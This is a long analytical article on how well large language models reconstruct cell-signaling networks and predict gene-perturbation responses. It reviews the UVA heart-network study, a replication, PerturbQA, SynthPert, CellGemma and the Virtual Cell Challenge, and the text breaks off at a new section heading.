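In 2025 the LLMs answered in ordinary text, and a program searched the text for patterns such as "ADRB2 stimulates RAC1". The program kept only statements that had a direction and a sign and involved relevant molecules. Each LLM worded its links slightly differently, so the program could miss a correct link. In 2026 the LLMs had to fill in separate fields for the source, the target and the type of action, which nearly eliminates this problem. The new format could therefore have raised recall even with the same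 LLMs.

The team also changed the instructions, from telling the LLM to "simply list" the links to asking for "plausible interactions", which may lead an LLM to include less certain links. That would tend to raise recall and lower precision. Since the team didn't measure precision in 2025, the published figures can't show whether the newer LLMs were better at identifying links or just less selective.

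The team also chose LLMs from more expensive product lines the second time. Claude 3.7 was a Sonnet, the line below Opus, and GPT-5.2 Pro is a version of GPT-5.2 that does more computation for each answer. The 2026 paper describes its LLMs as reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and GPT-4.1 doesn't do this. The comparison therefore isn't simply between an older and a newer version of the same product.

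It isn't certain which Gemini model gave all the answers. Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March 2026 and redirected any later requests under that name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The reviews appeared in January and the revision in July, but the team doesn't give the dates of its runs.

The preprint also doesn't mention pruning, a temperature or a limit on the length of the answers, all of which the 2026 paper describes. If the team simulated the complete networks in 2025 and the pruned ones in 2026, the two sets of accuracies would measure different things. The lowest scores are identical, which suggests that the procedure was similar but doesn't prove it.

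Finally, each range shows only the extremes across three LLMs and ten runs of each, so one unusual run could move either end by several points. The team could show more by publishing the average for each LLM in both years. Even then, readers would need a control, such as GPT-4.1 answering in the new format, to separate the effect of the LLM from the effect of the format. The team saved the 2025 answers as text files, so it could also reprocess them with a better program to see how many links the first one missed.

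### ReconBench, a partial replication

In late April 2026, Amanfu repeated part of the 2025 test and published the results under the name ReconBench. He gave the same three families of older LLMs the gene list of the growth network, in batches of 20, and ran each LLM ten times. He also measured precision.

| LLM | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.2% | 50.5% | 53.7% |
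| GPT-4.1 | 24.4% | 29.5% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.2% | 44.4% | 0.4% |

The result for Claude agrees well with the preprint, in which Claude 3.7 was the best LLM on this network and gave similar results in repeated runs. The highest recall in the preprint was 58.12%. The curated network has 193 links in ReconBench, so Claude found about 110 of them per run and listed about 108 links that are not in the network.

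The result for GPT-4.1 doesn't agree with the UVA team's results, because its recall over ten runs was lower than the lowest they reported for any LLM on this network. OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime, or Amanfu's program may have missed some links.

For Gemini, the program was clearly the problem. The percentages fit a total of only nine links counted across all ten runs, four of them correct. Gemini listed many more, but it wrote each one as two names and an effect separated by commas. The program searched for verbs and arrows, so it missed nearly all of them.

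Amanfu based the program on the preprint's method, so the same kind of mismatch could also have affected the original test, though much less. The lowest recall in the preprint for the growth network was 26.70%, so the UVA team's program must have been able to read a good share of Gemini's answers, but it may have missed some. Gemini had the lowest recall of the three LLMs in the preprint, and the way it wrote the links could explain part of the gap. ReconBench makes this more plausible but doesn't measure it.

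Amanfu earned his PhD in Saucerman's laboratory, but that connection matters less here than it would in a study that required more judgment. Once a program has extracted the links, comparing them with a list is mechanical, and Amanfu published both the one result that matched and the two that didn't. The connection matters more for the choice of answer key, because ReconBench uses the laboratory's own network and so can't reveal errors in it. His website summarizes the outcome as "Recall reproduces", which is true only of Claude.

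ReconBench is therefore useful evidence for one number in the preprint. It doesn't include the other two heart networks, any simulations, or any of the LLMs from the 2026 version.

### Where the tested LLMs stand now

By December 2026, the companies' leading public LLMs were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Anthropic alone had released four versions of Opus since Claude Opus 4.6. The study's scores are therefore for LLMs from around the beginning of the year and don't show the limit of what LLMs can do today.

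No rerun with any of these three newer LLMs appears to have been published, and eLife's page for the study lists no citations. Newer LLMs would probably recover more links, given how much they have improved at other scientific tasks. It is hard to predict how many more from two runs with different methods. Between those runs, the best recall rose by six points for the growth network and 16 for the stretch network.

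Some of the older LLMs are no longer available. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its own service on 19 February 2026, but some partner companies set their own retirement dates, which may be how Amanfu could still use it in April. Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4.1 would leave ChatGPT on 13 February but remain available to programmers for the time being. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had been unavailable for four months when the revised study came out, so readers could not repeat that part of it. Anthropic acknowledges that such retirements deprive researchers of LLMs they need for comparative studies.

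Claude Opus 4.6 is still available, and Anthropic has promised to keep it until at least 5 February 2027, so researchers could retest it alongside the newest LLMs. If its scores were about the same as those the UVA team got, they could be fairly confident that any improvement came from the newer LLMs rather than from a difference in procedure.

### A fair rerun

A fair rerun would keep the 2026 study's prompt, answer format, gene lists in batches of 20, curated networks and method of counting links. It would also keep the pruning, the AND rules, the simulation settings and the test experiments. The LLMs should have no web access, because they could find the curated networks and the team's published answers there.

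The UVA team set the temperature to 1.0, but Google now advises against using this setting, and the latest version of Anthropic's programming interface rejects it. Researchers comparing the newest LLMs with older ones would have to leave the newest at their defaults and set the older ones to match where they still can.

The other is the limit of 10,000 tokens. Some companies count an LLM's intermediate reasoning towards such a limit, so an LLM that reasons at length could reach it before finishing its list. Keeping the same limit could put the newest LLMs at a disadvantage. It would be fairer to give every LLM, including Opus 4.6, enough tokens to finish, and to report how many answers were cut off.

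The researchers should also record the exact version of each LLM and the date of each run, and publish the recall, precision and perturbation accuracy for each of the ten runs instead of only the range.

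## Can LLMs predict a cell's response when asked directly?

In the UVA study, the LLMs listed links between molecules, and a simulation turned the links into predictions. Other researchers skip the simulation and have a model predict the outcome directly. The best recent results come from models trained on measurements of cells. In tests published in 2025, general-purpose LLMs did only somewhat better than chance, and some did no better than chance.

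The newest figures come from *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026). CellGemma, from Google DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania, is a language model that represents each gene as a token and was trained on measurements from more than 564 million single cells. The researchers compared its predicted changes in gene activity with measured ones in 32 test settings. It recovered 49% of the achievable signal, versus 33% for a baseline that always predicts an average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth.

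The team also used CellGemma to choose experiments. They wanted thyroid cancer cells to display more of a protein called GPNMB, so that engineered immune cells could recognize and kill them. They simulated the effects of 15,000 compounds and of silencing genes across the genome, then tested some of the candidates in the laboratory. Several compounds raised GPNMB and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, although the effect varied between cell lines. The model can therefore find useful candidates, but these tests don't show how often its individual predictions are right.

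CellGemma's training differs greatly from that of GPT, Gemini or Claude, so a biologist can't use its scores to predict how well one of those would do. Nobody appears to have published results on such questions for the leading general-purpose LLMs of late 2026, so the evidence comes from older and mostly much smaller LLMs.

### PerturbQA

*Contextualizing Biological Perturbation Experiments Through Language* (Wu, Littman and colleagues, 2025) introduced PerturbQA, a set of questions built from gene-silencing experiments. Researchers used CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) to turn down one chosen gene in a cell, then measured the RNA made from thousands of other genes to gauge how active each one was. The questions cover four types of lab-grown human cell: K562 (leukemia), RPE1 (retina), HepG2 (liver cancer) and Jurkat (T cells of the immune system).

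Each question concerns a silenced gene and a second gene that might respond. In one task, the model predicts whether the second gene's activity changes. In another, the model is told that the activity changed and must predict whether it rose or fell.

In one example, Wu and colleagues asked an LLM whether silencing the gene AARS2 in K562 cells changes the activity of the gene AAK1. AARS2 codes for an enzyme needed to make proteins in mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. AAK1 helps regulate how the cell takes in material from outside. The researchers gave the LLM descriptions of both genes and the results of related experiments. It answered "no" because silencing genes similar to AARS2 had not affected genes similar to AAK1.

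A model can't look up many of these answers. Only about 3% of the gene pairs code for proteins known to interact physically, and only about 20% share any entry in the databases that Wu and colleagues searched. The data for HepG2 and Jurkat also came out after they had downloaded those databases. But the questions and answers are now public, so newer LLMs may have seen them in training.

The scores are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measure how well a model ranks cases. Suppose a gene responded when researchers silenced A or B, but not when they silenced C, D or E. A model gives A and B scores of 0.8 and 0.3, and gives C, D and E scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a silencing that had an effect with one that didn't. The model scores the one that had an effect higher in five of the six pairs, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores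 would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

Wu and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each responding gene and then averaged the results. Otherwise, a model could score well just by knowing which genes, such as those involved in stress, respond to almost anything.

They compared several methods:

| Method | Does activity change? | Does it rise or fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Known physical interaction | 0.52–0.54 | – |
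| GEARS, a neural network that uses gene databases | 0.48–0.54 | 0.51–0.64 |
| scGPT, a model trained on single-cell data | 0.48–0.52 | 0.48–0.53 |
| GenePT, a classifier that uses text descriptions of genes | 0.54–0.57 | 0.53–0.58 |
| LLM, answer only | 0.51–0.52 | 0.49–0.50 |
| LLM, reasoning from gene descriptions | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.53 |
| Results of related experiments, no LLM | 0.55–0.58 | 0.50 |
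| SUMMER: LLM with descriptions and related results | 0.58–0.61 | 0.62–0.66 |

The ranges cover the four cell lines. Without related results, the LLM performed at chance whether or not it reasoned first. SUMMER, Wu and colleagues' combined system, did best in most cases, but even at its best it ranked only about two pairs in three correctly.

The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 answered the questions. It was small even in 2025, so its chance-level scores are weak evidence of how a frontier LLM would perform. *Progressive Multi-Agent Reasoning for Biological Perturbation Prediction* (2026), which describes a team of cooperating LLMs, still uses the same scores for comparison, listing 0.49–0.50 for a plain LLM on the direction task.

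Wu and colleagues read SUMMER's explanations and found that it often got the direction of cause and effect wrong. If gene C acts on both genes A and B, silencing B shouldn't change A, but the LLM could predict a change because all three genes appear in the same pathway. The LLM did better at a third task, describing what a group of genes has in common. In 18 of 25 cases, a biologist judged that its description matched the one human experts had written.

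### Training an LLM on explanations

Phillips, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Biological Reasoning in LLMs via Synthetic Reasoning Traces*, trained another 8-billion-parameter LLM, SynthPert, for PerturbQA. They gave o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, a silenced gene, a second gene, the cell type and the measured outcome, and asked for a biological explanation. Another LLM graded each explanation, and the team kept only those rated "excellent". They trained SynthPert on the remaining explanations, about 14,000, which covered roughly 2% of the available training data.

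SynthPert predicted whether a gene changes with an AUROC of 0.70–0.79, compared with 0.58–0.61 for SUMMER. It predicted the direction of change with an AUROC of 0.65–0.73, which was better than SUMMER in three of the four cell lines.

Phillips and colleagues also set a more realistic task, in which the LLM had to choose among "up", "down" and "not changed" without being told whether the gene had responded. They emphasize the overall accuracy of 89%, compared with 52% for o4-mini. But about 86% of the test pairs in PerturbQA are unchanged, so always answering "not changed" would score about 86%.

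| | Overall accuracy | Unchanged genes identified | Rises identified | Falls identified | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not changed" | 86% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Small LLM before training | 15% | 12% | 32% | 38% | 27% |
| Small LLM trained on outcomes alone | 52% | 55% | 29% | 35% | 40% |
| o4-mini | 52% | 54% | 62% | 23% | 46% |
| SynthPert | 89% | 97% | 14% | 53% | 55% |

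The top row and the last column are calculated from the published figures. The average of the three gives each outcome equal weight, so it doesn't reward a model for choosing the most common answer. SynthPert still leads o4-mini on this measure, but by 9 points instead of 37.

SynthPert's main advantage is that it predicts changes more selectively. When it predicted a rise or a fall, it was right about half the time, roughly seven times as often as a random pick. The figure for o4-mini was 12–15%, about twice the random rate. A laboratory with money for a few dozen experiments would get far more hits from SynthPert's list, but the list would miss six out of every seven genes that become more active.

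It's not very surprising that SynthPert outperformed its teacher, o4-mini, because SynthPert had learned from explanations of real outcomes, while o4-mini answered the test questions from general knowledge. The more interesting comparison is with the LLM that Phillips and colleagues trained on the outcomes without explanations, which reached only 52%. That seems a weak baseline, though, because training on data in which most genes don't change should at least have taught the LLM to answer "not changed" most of the time.

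To check whether SynthPert had only learned how common each answer is, the team retrained it on equal numbers of the three outcomes. The results were about the same, which supports their view that it learned some biology. Its explanations were not always correct. In a sample of 17 explanations, an average of 92% of the statements were true when SynthPert's prediction was right, and 76% when it was wrong.

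To test SynthPert on an unfamiliar cell type, the team left all the RPE1 data out of its training. SynthPert was 87% accurate on RPE1, but always answering "not changed" would again have been right about 86% of the time. SynthPert's average across the three outcomes was 51%, against 42% for o4-mini, so it did carry over some of what it had learned. The training data from the other cells may have included the same silenced genes, which would make the task easier than predicting the effect of silencing an unfamiliar gene in an unfamiliar cell.

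### Inferring causal links without examples

The UVA team asked LLMs for links supported by the literature and compared them with networks built from the literature. *Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Inference of Causal Structures in Biology* (Newsham, Kovačević and colleagues, 2025) instead compared an LLM's links with experimental results. "Zero-shot" means the LLM received no examples from the data.

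The researchers chose 100 genes that often appear in cancer research and asked Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter LLM from Google, about all 9,900 ordered pairs. For each pair, the LLM gave a probability that the first gene causally affects the second. The researchers counted an effect as real if silencing the first gene in K562 cells significantly changed the second's activity, either directly or through intermediate genes.

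When the prompt contained only the gene names, the AUROC was 0.587. It rose to 0.617 when the prompt included the type of cancer, and to 0.625, the best result in the study, when the prompt also specified that the experiment had measured RNA. For example, the experiment showed that the gene ATR affects CD47 but not the reverse. Given only the gene names, the LLM put the probability that ATR affects CD47 at 0.25 and the probability of the reverse at 0.15. When the prompt included the type of cancer, these became 0.35 and 0.05.

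Two of the UVA prompts didn't mention the heart. Naming the cells in those prompts might also have helped, though the gain here was small and came from a different LLM.

Adding passages from papers about the two genes to the prompt made the predictions worse, and the AUROC of the best prompt fell from 0.625 to 0.567. Newsham and colleagues suggest that the extra text made the LLM less likely to give a definite answer. They also found that pairs mentioned together in the literature were not significantly more likely to show an effect in the experiment. Their search found no relevant passages for about 40% of the pairs.

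The protein-interaction database STRING scored 0.460, slightly below chance. In the UVA study, a database had higher recall than the LLMs. The two results are compatible because the UVA answer keys, like the database, came from the literature, while this experiment measured what happened in one kind of cell. STRING was also an easy baseline to beat, since its scores have no direction and aren't meant to show cause and effect.

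### Why strong baselines matter

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders compared deep learning models with simple calculations in a 2025 *Nature Methods* paper whose title states the result: *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. According to Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026), they tested how well seven models, five of them trained on large collections of single-cell data, predicted what happens when researchers activate two genes at once.

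The simplest baseline adds up the effects of activating each gene alone. If gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 2 units and gene B raises it by 1, the baseline predicts an increase of 3 units when both are activated. It does not account for interactions between A and B, so if the true increase is 5, it misses the extra 2 units. A more sophisticated model should be able to predict those. All seven models had larger errors than this baseline, and none did better than a prediction of no change.

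The finding concerns models of gene activity, but a high score for an LLM that answers in words may also come from something much simpler than an understanding of cells. For example, always answering "not changed" scores 86%.

Miller and colleagues disputed the result in a reply, arguing that deep-learning models do outperform "uninformative baselines" when the measures are well calibrated. The reply doesn't directly contradict the 2025 title, because an additive baseline uses real measurements of both genes and so isn't uninformative. *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?*, a paper from October 2026, cites both the reply and Systema, a method for testing whether a model predicts more than the changes common to many perturbations.

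The choice of measure matters a great deal. Most genes barely respond to a perturbation, so a model that copies the cell's original state will produce a prediction close to the final state. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) reports that all the models it covers approximated the overall activity after a perturbation, but that their predictions of the change itself correlated only modestly with the measurements.

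CellGemma's lead over the average response is a meaningful advance, particularly since no other broad model in that comparison beat the same baseline. But the result doesn't settle whether models can predict how genes interact, because the average response is a different baseline from the sum of two measured effects.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, runs an annual contest in predicting how cells respond to silenced genes. In *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, gmdbioinformatics reports that contestants in the 2025 edition raised their scores by transforming their data, and that transformed random data sometimes scored higher than the top models. A regression model also reached the top of the contest, according to Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top*. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* acknowledges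 that the models didn't yet consistently do better than simpler approaches.

The institute made the 2026 contest harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) said teams would receive no training data and would have to predict responses in six cell lines from measurements of undisturbed cells. The final test covered three of the lines, with 300 silenced genes.

Illumina (2026), a maker of DNA-sequencing machines, announced on 19 November that its team had won Arc's virtual cell competition. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, gives scores of 0.4399 for Illumina, 0.3348 for FlowState (two independent researchers) and 0.3263 for the drug company Xaira Therapeutics.

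The top five teams started from experiments that had silenced the same gene in another kind of cell, then adjusted the results to the new cell. None relied on a model alone. Public experiments on K562 cells already covered 277 of the 300 genes, and Illumina could also draw on its own atlas of more than 200 cell lines. FlowState, which had no laboratory, combined 222 public datasets. Xaira had a large model trained on more than 37 million cells, but still combined the model's predictions with measured results.

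The models' main weakness was that they adjusted their predictions too little for the new cell. When the institute examined ten leading models, their predictions for the same silenced gene in different cells had a similarity of 0.77–0.89, while the measured responses had a similarity of only 0.55. David Burke, an adviser to the institute, said the models don't yet add much to a direct measurement in another cell line.

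The models also predicted too many changes. In the institute's data for this analysis, silencing a gene typically changed 22–44 other genes significantly, but Illumina's model predicted about 500. The winning entry thus had the best overall score despite a large error of this kind.

### Why the scores can't be compared with the UVA percentages

SynthPert's 89% may seem to show that asking directly works far better than simulating, since the best UVA simulation matched 33% of experiments. The two figures measure different things:

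| | UVA simulations | PerturbQA |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | Heart-muscle cells and fibroblasts | Leukemia, retina, liver-cancer and T-cell lines |
| Perturbation | Hormones, drugs, stretch, blocked proteins | One silenced gene |
| Outcome | Activity of proteins and genes, cell size | RNA from one gene |
| Main score | Share of experiments matched | AUROC |
| Random guessing | 33% | 0.5 |
| Always "no change" | About 6–17% (inferred) | 0.5, or 86% accuracy |

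The last row makes the biggest difference. A network that never responds probably fails most of the UVA tests, but in PerturbQA, always predicting no response would give a higher accuracy than o4-mini's. An AUROC can't be converted into a share of matched experiments either, because it measures how well cases are ranked and doesn't require a decision on each case.

The UVA test results come from published papers, often about well-known drugs and hormones, and an LLM may have read those papers, whereas PerturbQA mostly covers pairs of genes that nobody had studied together before.

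Researchers could easily run a fair comparison by describing each UVA test experiment to the same three LLMs, asking whether the measured molecule rises, falls or stays the same, and scoring the answers as the UVA team scored its simulations. If an LLM did much better when asked directly, its networks would be missing information that the LLM contains. The LLM might also be repeating results from papers in its training data, so the researchers would need to include some unpublished experiments.

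### What the two lines of work agree on

The UVA and PerturbQA results both suggest that knowing facts about genes isn't enough to predict a cell's response. The LLMs in the UVA study reproduced many textbook links, and the small LLM in PerturbQA described groups of genes well, but neither ability led to reliable predictions. In both cases, a prediction depends on getting the direction and the intermediate steps right, which a loose association between two genes doesn't provide.

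The contest models learned from measurements instead of text, but like the LLMs in the UVA study, they did better on what many kinds of cell have in common than on what is specific to one kind. More text alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. The improvements in PerturbQA and the contest came largely from measured outcomes, which the UVA team didn't give to its LLMs.

However, the UVA simulations probably missed many responses, while o4-mini and the leading contest models predicted many changes that didn't happen. Among o4-mini's direct answers, the predicted effects therefore need checking before the predictions of no change.

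## What could make LLM-built networks more reliable?

One of the two reviewers of the UVA study thought that researchers already knew general-purpose LLMs lack accuracy, and that the paper should have given concrete recommendations for LLMs specialized in signaling networks. The reviewer called such recommendations "completely absent". The 2025 preprint's closing sentence did mention both human-LLM collaboration and AI models made for the task. In their reply, Tewari and colleagues answered the reviewer's four numbered criticisms but not the one about missing recommendations. Their revised paper adds a third idea, a team of AI agents (LLMs that work through a task in several steps, often with software tools) in which some propose reactions and others review them.

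The team tested none of these ideas, so the evidence comes from other groups working on related problems.

### People and LLMs working together

The simplest arrangement is to have an LLM draft the list of links and a biologist check each one. Checking would remove wrong links but wouldn't add the missing ones, which were the main reason the UVA simulations failed.

The biologist therefore also has to look for gaps, and a simulation can show where to start. If no stimulus changes the activity of the ANP gene, for example, the network probably lacks a link to that gene. With a list of such unresponsive nodes, the biologist could focus their reading on the parts of the network that the LLMs covered worst.

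Another option is to give the LLM papers to work from. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systems Biology Reconstruction of Diabetic Bone Marrow Dysfunction* (2026) describes how researchers chose papers in advance and had LLMs build a network from them. The researchers then froze the network and assessed whether it was biologically plausible. Its links are easier to trace to their sources than those in the UVA study, where the LLMs answered without any papers. But checking plausibility is a weaker test than comparing a network with experiments, as the UVA team did. Extra text can also make an LLM's predictions worse, as it did for a small LLM in tests by Newsham and colleagues.

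Checkers also need a strict definition of a correct link. *Humans and machines in biomedical knowledge curation* gives one for statements that software extracted from papers on an inherited heart-muscle disease. A statement was correct only if both molecules, their labels, the type of interaction and its direction matched what a careful human curator would have written. A simulation needs this strictness because a link with the right molecules but the wrong direction sends the signal the wrong way.

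### Why the LLMs' citations were little help

Someone checking a network would want to start with the paper cited for each link, but the older LLMs rarely gave accurate PubMed IDs, the numbers that identify papers in the main index of biomedical research. In their 2025 preprint, Tewari and colleagues don't report how many IDs were wrong or describe the errors. A wrong ID might match no paper, an unrelated paper, or a relevant paper that doesn't support the link.

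The 2026 paper omits this finding. Its answer format has no field for a reference, so the study doesn't show whether the newer LLMs cite more accurately.

A wrong PubMed ID is not evidence against the link. The IDs are arbitrary numbers, so an LLM could have learned from hundreds of papers that protein kinase A activates CREB without being able to reproduce the ID of any of them. A correct ID doesn't prove the link either, because the paper may report something else. A biologist therefore has to check the citation and the link separately. At ten minutes per link, checking 300 links would take 50 hours, which is much of the reading time the LLM was supposed to save.

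An LLM with a literature search could copy the number from the search result instead of recalling it. *GeneAgent*, a system that describes what a group of genes does, splits an LLM's answer into separate claims, looks up the genes in curated databases, and marks each claim as supported, partially supported or refuted. The same method could catch errors in well-known pathways, but it would be less useful for links specific to heart cells, which the databases also cover poorly.

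### Training a model for the task

In *PertReason*, Kim, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a small LLM to predict how genes respond to drugs and genetic perturbations, and gave it known pathways to reason from. Given a cell type, a perturbation and a gene, the model answers "up", "down" or "unchanged".

Before the model answers, a program searches a knowledge graph, a large network of published interactions, for routes from the perturbed gene to the measured one. It adjusts the weight of each link to the cell:

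$$w_{cell} = w_{general} \times \gamma_{source} \times \gamma_{target}$$

Each $\gamma$ is smaller if the gene has little activity in that type of cell before the perturbation. For example, a link with a general weight of 0.8 and factors of 0.9 and 0.2 has a weight of 0.144 in this cell, so the program will tend to choose another route. It then adds the chosen routes to the prompt.

The adjustment addresses one likely weakness of the UVA networks, which is that some of their links are real but belong to another kind of cell. It can't add a heart-specific link that the knowledge graph lacks.

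Kim and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the separate accuracies for genes whose expression rises, falls or stays the same. The comparison of SynthPert with o4-mini used the same measure. Random guessing would score about 0.333.

| | No routes | Routes not adjusted to the cell | Routes adjusted to the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.343 | – | 0.364 |
| After training on outcomes and explanations | 0.677 | 0.666 | 0.681 |
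| After further reinforcement learning | 0.695 | – | 0.704 |

The adjusted routes raised the untrained model's score by about two points and the trained model's by less than half a point. Using unadjusted routes gave slightly lower scores than using no routes. Training helped far more, adding more than 30 points. On a smaller sample of the questions, OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.437 without this training.

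When Kim and colleagues gave the trained model only routes that agreed with the measured outcome, it reached 0.792. Nobody could do this in practice, because it requires already knowing the outcome, but it suggests that better routes would help more.

The training improved the predictions more than the explanations. Without routes in the prompt, 46% of the trained model's answers were correct but came with a chain of links that was broken or missed more than half of the reference route. With adjusted routes, this share fell to 1.8%, but the model could then copy links from the prompt. The UVA networks had the opposite problem, with many correct links and few correct predictions. A biologist therefore can't assume that a model that predicts well will also give the right links.

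The reference routes are uncertain too. A biologist checked 160 of them against the literature and judged 58.1% supported, 38.8% uncertain and 3.1% unsupported. The training data came from six laboratory cell lines and four types of immune cell, so the results may not apply to heart muscle.

### Borrowing measurements from similar drugs

Xiong, Huetter and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Retrieval for Prediction of Molecular Perturbation Responses*, gave an LLM a narrower job. To predict how a cell line will respond to an untested drug, a GPT-5-class LLM chooses up to ten similar drugs from a list of those already measured in the same cell line. The prompt asks it to consider which pathways the drugs affect and whether those pathways matter in that cell. A program then averages the measured changes:

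$$\hat{\Delta}_{c,d} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Delta_{c,d_i}$$

Here $\Delta_{c,d_i}$ is the change in gene activity that drug $d_i$ caused in cell line $c$, and $k$ is the number of drugs chosen. If three chosen drugs raised a gene's activity by 2, 1 and 3 units, the predicted increase is 2 units. The LLM doesn't have to give the size of a change or list the steps between the drug and the gene, so the prediction can still be good even if the LLM doesn't know one of those steps.

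Xiong and colleagues compared the method with several baselines, including simple averages and choosing drugs by chemical similarity. For cell lines withheld from training, the method's correlation with the measured responses was more than 0.15 higher than that of the averages. However, the method as they define it uses measurements from the target cell line, which the competing methods didn't have in this test. Part of the gain may therefore come from those measurements and not from the LLM's choices.

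The comparison is fairer when the average response of the same cell line is available as a baseline. In that test, the two methods predicted the size of the changes about equally well, but the LLM-guided method predicted the direction correctly for a larger share of genes, by over 20 percentage points. Xiong and colleagues didn't compare the LLM-guided method with the same LLM answering unaided, so the gain from retrieval itself is unknown.

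They also describe several ways the method fails. The LLM sometimes names drugs that aren't on the list, and its matches are less informative for little-studied drugs. The average becomes unreliable when few valid matches remain. For heart cells, researchers would first need a large collection of measured drug responses, and the method still wouldn't give them a network that explains the predictions.

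### Teams of agents

Tewari and colleagues support the proposer–reviewer idea by citing the Virtual Lab, which Swanson and colleagues published in *Nature* in July 2025. Its main test was to design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that bind to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19.

Stanford University's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025) describes a team of AI agents that work together on a research problem. A human researcher gives the problem to an agent that acts as principal investigator, the head of the laboratory. In the Stanford project, that agent created specialists in immunology, computational biology and machine learning. A critic agent looks for errors in the others' proposals. The agents discuss the problem in group and one-on-one meetings, and the researchers can read the transcripts and step in.

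According to CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built 'scientists' get the job*, the humans contributed only about 1% of the words. James Zou, one of the project's two senior scientists, calls the critic "quite essential" and credits it with reducing hallucinations, false statements that LLMs make up. The account gives no figure for the reduction.

The agents modified four known nanobodies with the help of protein-modeling software and proposed 92 new versions. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report in *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, a commentary on the project, that bacteria produced more than 90% of the designs as soluble proteins. Two designs gained the ability to bind to recent variants, one to JN.1 and KP.3 and the other to JN.1 alone. Kim, Kwon and colleagues note that further tests must show whether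 the nanobodies neutralize the virus and are safe.

Two successes out of 92 can be a good result in protein design, because researchers test the candidates in the laboratory and discard the failures. But the links in a network model have to work together, and nobody would test all of them in the laboratory. The Virtual Lab therefore shows that agents can produce useful candidates, but not that a critic can make a list of links reliable.

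The UVA team's pruning gives a better idea of what a critic could achieve. If the curated networks are complete, it removed the same links a perfect critic would, yet the pruned networks still matched only 6–33% of experiments. Reviewer agents that only reject links can't solve the main problem, and overly strict ones would make it worse by removing correct links.

Reviewers could help if the proposing agents listed many more links. If a perfect reviewer kept only the correct links from all 30 runs for the growth network, recall would be 83%, compared with 64% for the best single run. If each link is equally likely to be present, the share of intact five-link chains would rise from about 11% to 39%. Real reviewers would make mistakes, so 39% is optimistic.

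The information available to the reviewer also matters. In *AI Scientists for Building Virtual-Cell Models* (2025), expert agents write plans for models of cells, review each other's plans and revise them with feedback from a critic. All the experts in a run use the same LLM, so they could easily make the same mistakes. Using LLMs from different companies may not be enough, since Claude and GPT shared many false positives in the UVA study. A reviewer agent with access to papers or databases would have a better basis for rejecting a link.

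### Learning from experiments

The LLMs in the UVA study got no feedback on how their networks behaved. An agent that could run the simulation might detect that isoproterenol has no effect on the ANP gene and look for the missing link. In *Morpheus.AI* (2026), agents wrote tissue models based on 15 published studies, ran them and used the results to repair failed attempts. With a leading LLM, the models met 83–86% of the criteria set for each study, at less than $4 per model. However, an LLM did the scoring, and modeling a tissue poses different problems from modeling a network of a hundred molecules.

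*Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether LLMs can work out a network from experiments alone. Its benchmark, SciGym, uses published simulations of biochemical systems. The LLM receives a list of molecules but none of the reactions. The researchers replaced the molecules' names with random codes so the LLM can't rely on what it has read about them.

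The LLM then has up to 20 rounds to experiment and analyze the data. In each experiment, it changes the starting amount of a molecule, and the hidden system returns the amounts of all the molecules over time. The LLM can write code to analyze these data and test its proposed system. When it is ready, it submits a complete set of reactions.

Duan and colleagues tested six LLMs on 137 systems with fewer than ten reactions each. These are the results for the three larger ones:

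| | F1 for reactions | F1 when modifiers must also match | Simulation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.338 | 0.182 | 0.321 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.305 | 0.169 | 0.362 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.304 | 0.174 | 0.461 |

All six LLMs did better with experiments than without them, so they learned from the data. But they rarely identified modifiers, which are molecules, such as enzymes, that change the speed of a reaction without being used up. They found at most 9% of the links between a modifier and a product. This weakness would matter a great deal for signaling networks, where one protein often changes another without being used up.

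The LLMs also did worse on larger systems. As the number of reactions rose from two to ten, the simulation error of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 increased from about 0.1 to 0.55. The proposed systems became less accurate when Duan and colleagues changed the starting amounts, which suggests that the LLMs had partly fitted them to the particular experiments they had run. Real experiments would be harder, because SciGym's data contain no measurement errors.

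The study's LLMs date from early 2025, and current ones would probably do much better. But *LUCA* (2026), which had seven leading LLM agents experiment on artificial gene networks, found that agents often intervened successfully without correctly diagnosing the network.

Testing a network that an agent has repaired this way requires experiments the agent has not seen. If the agent changes the growth network until it matches all 114 test experiments, the score no longer measures how well the network predicts new ones.

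### Checking one proposed reaction

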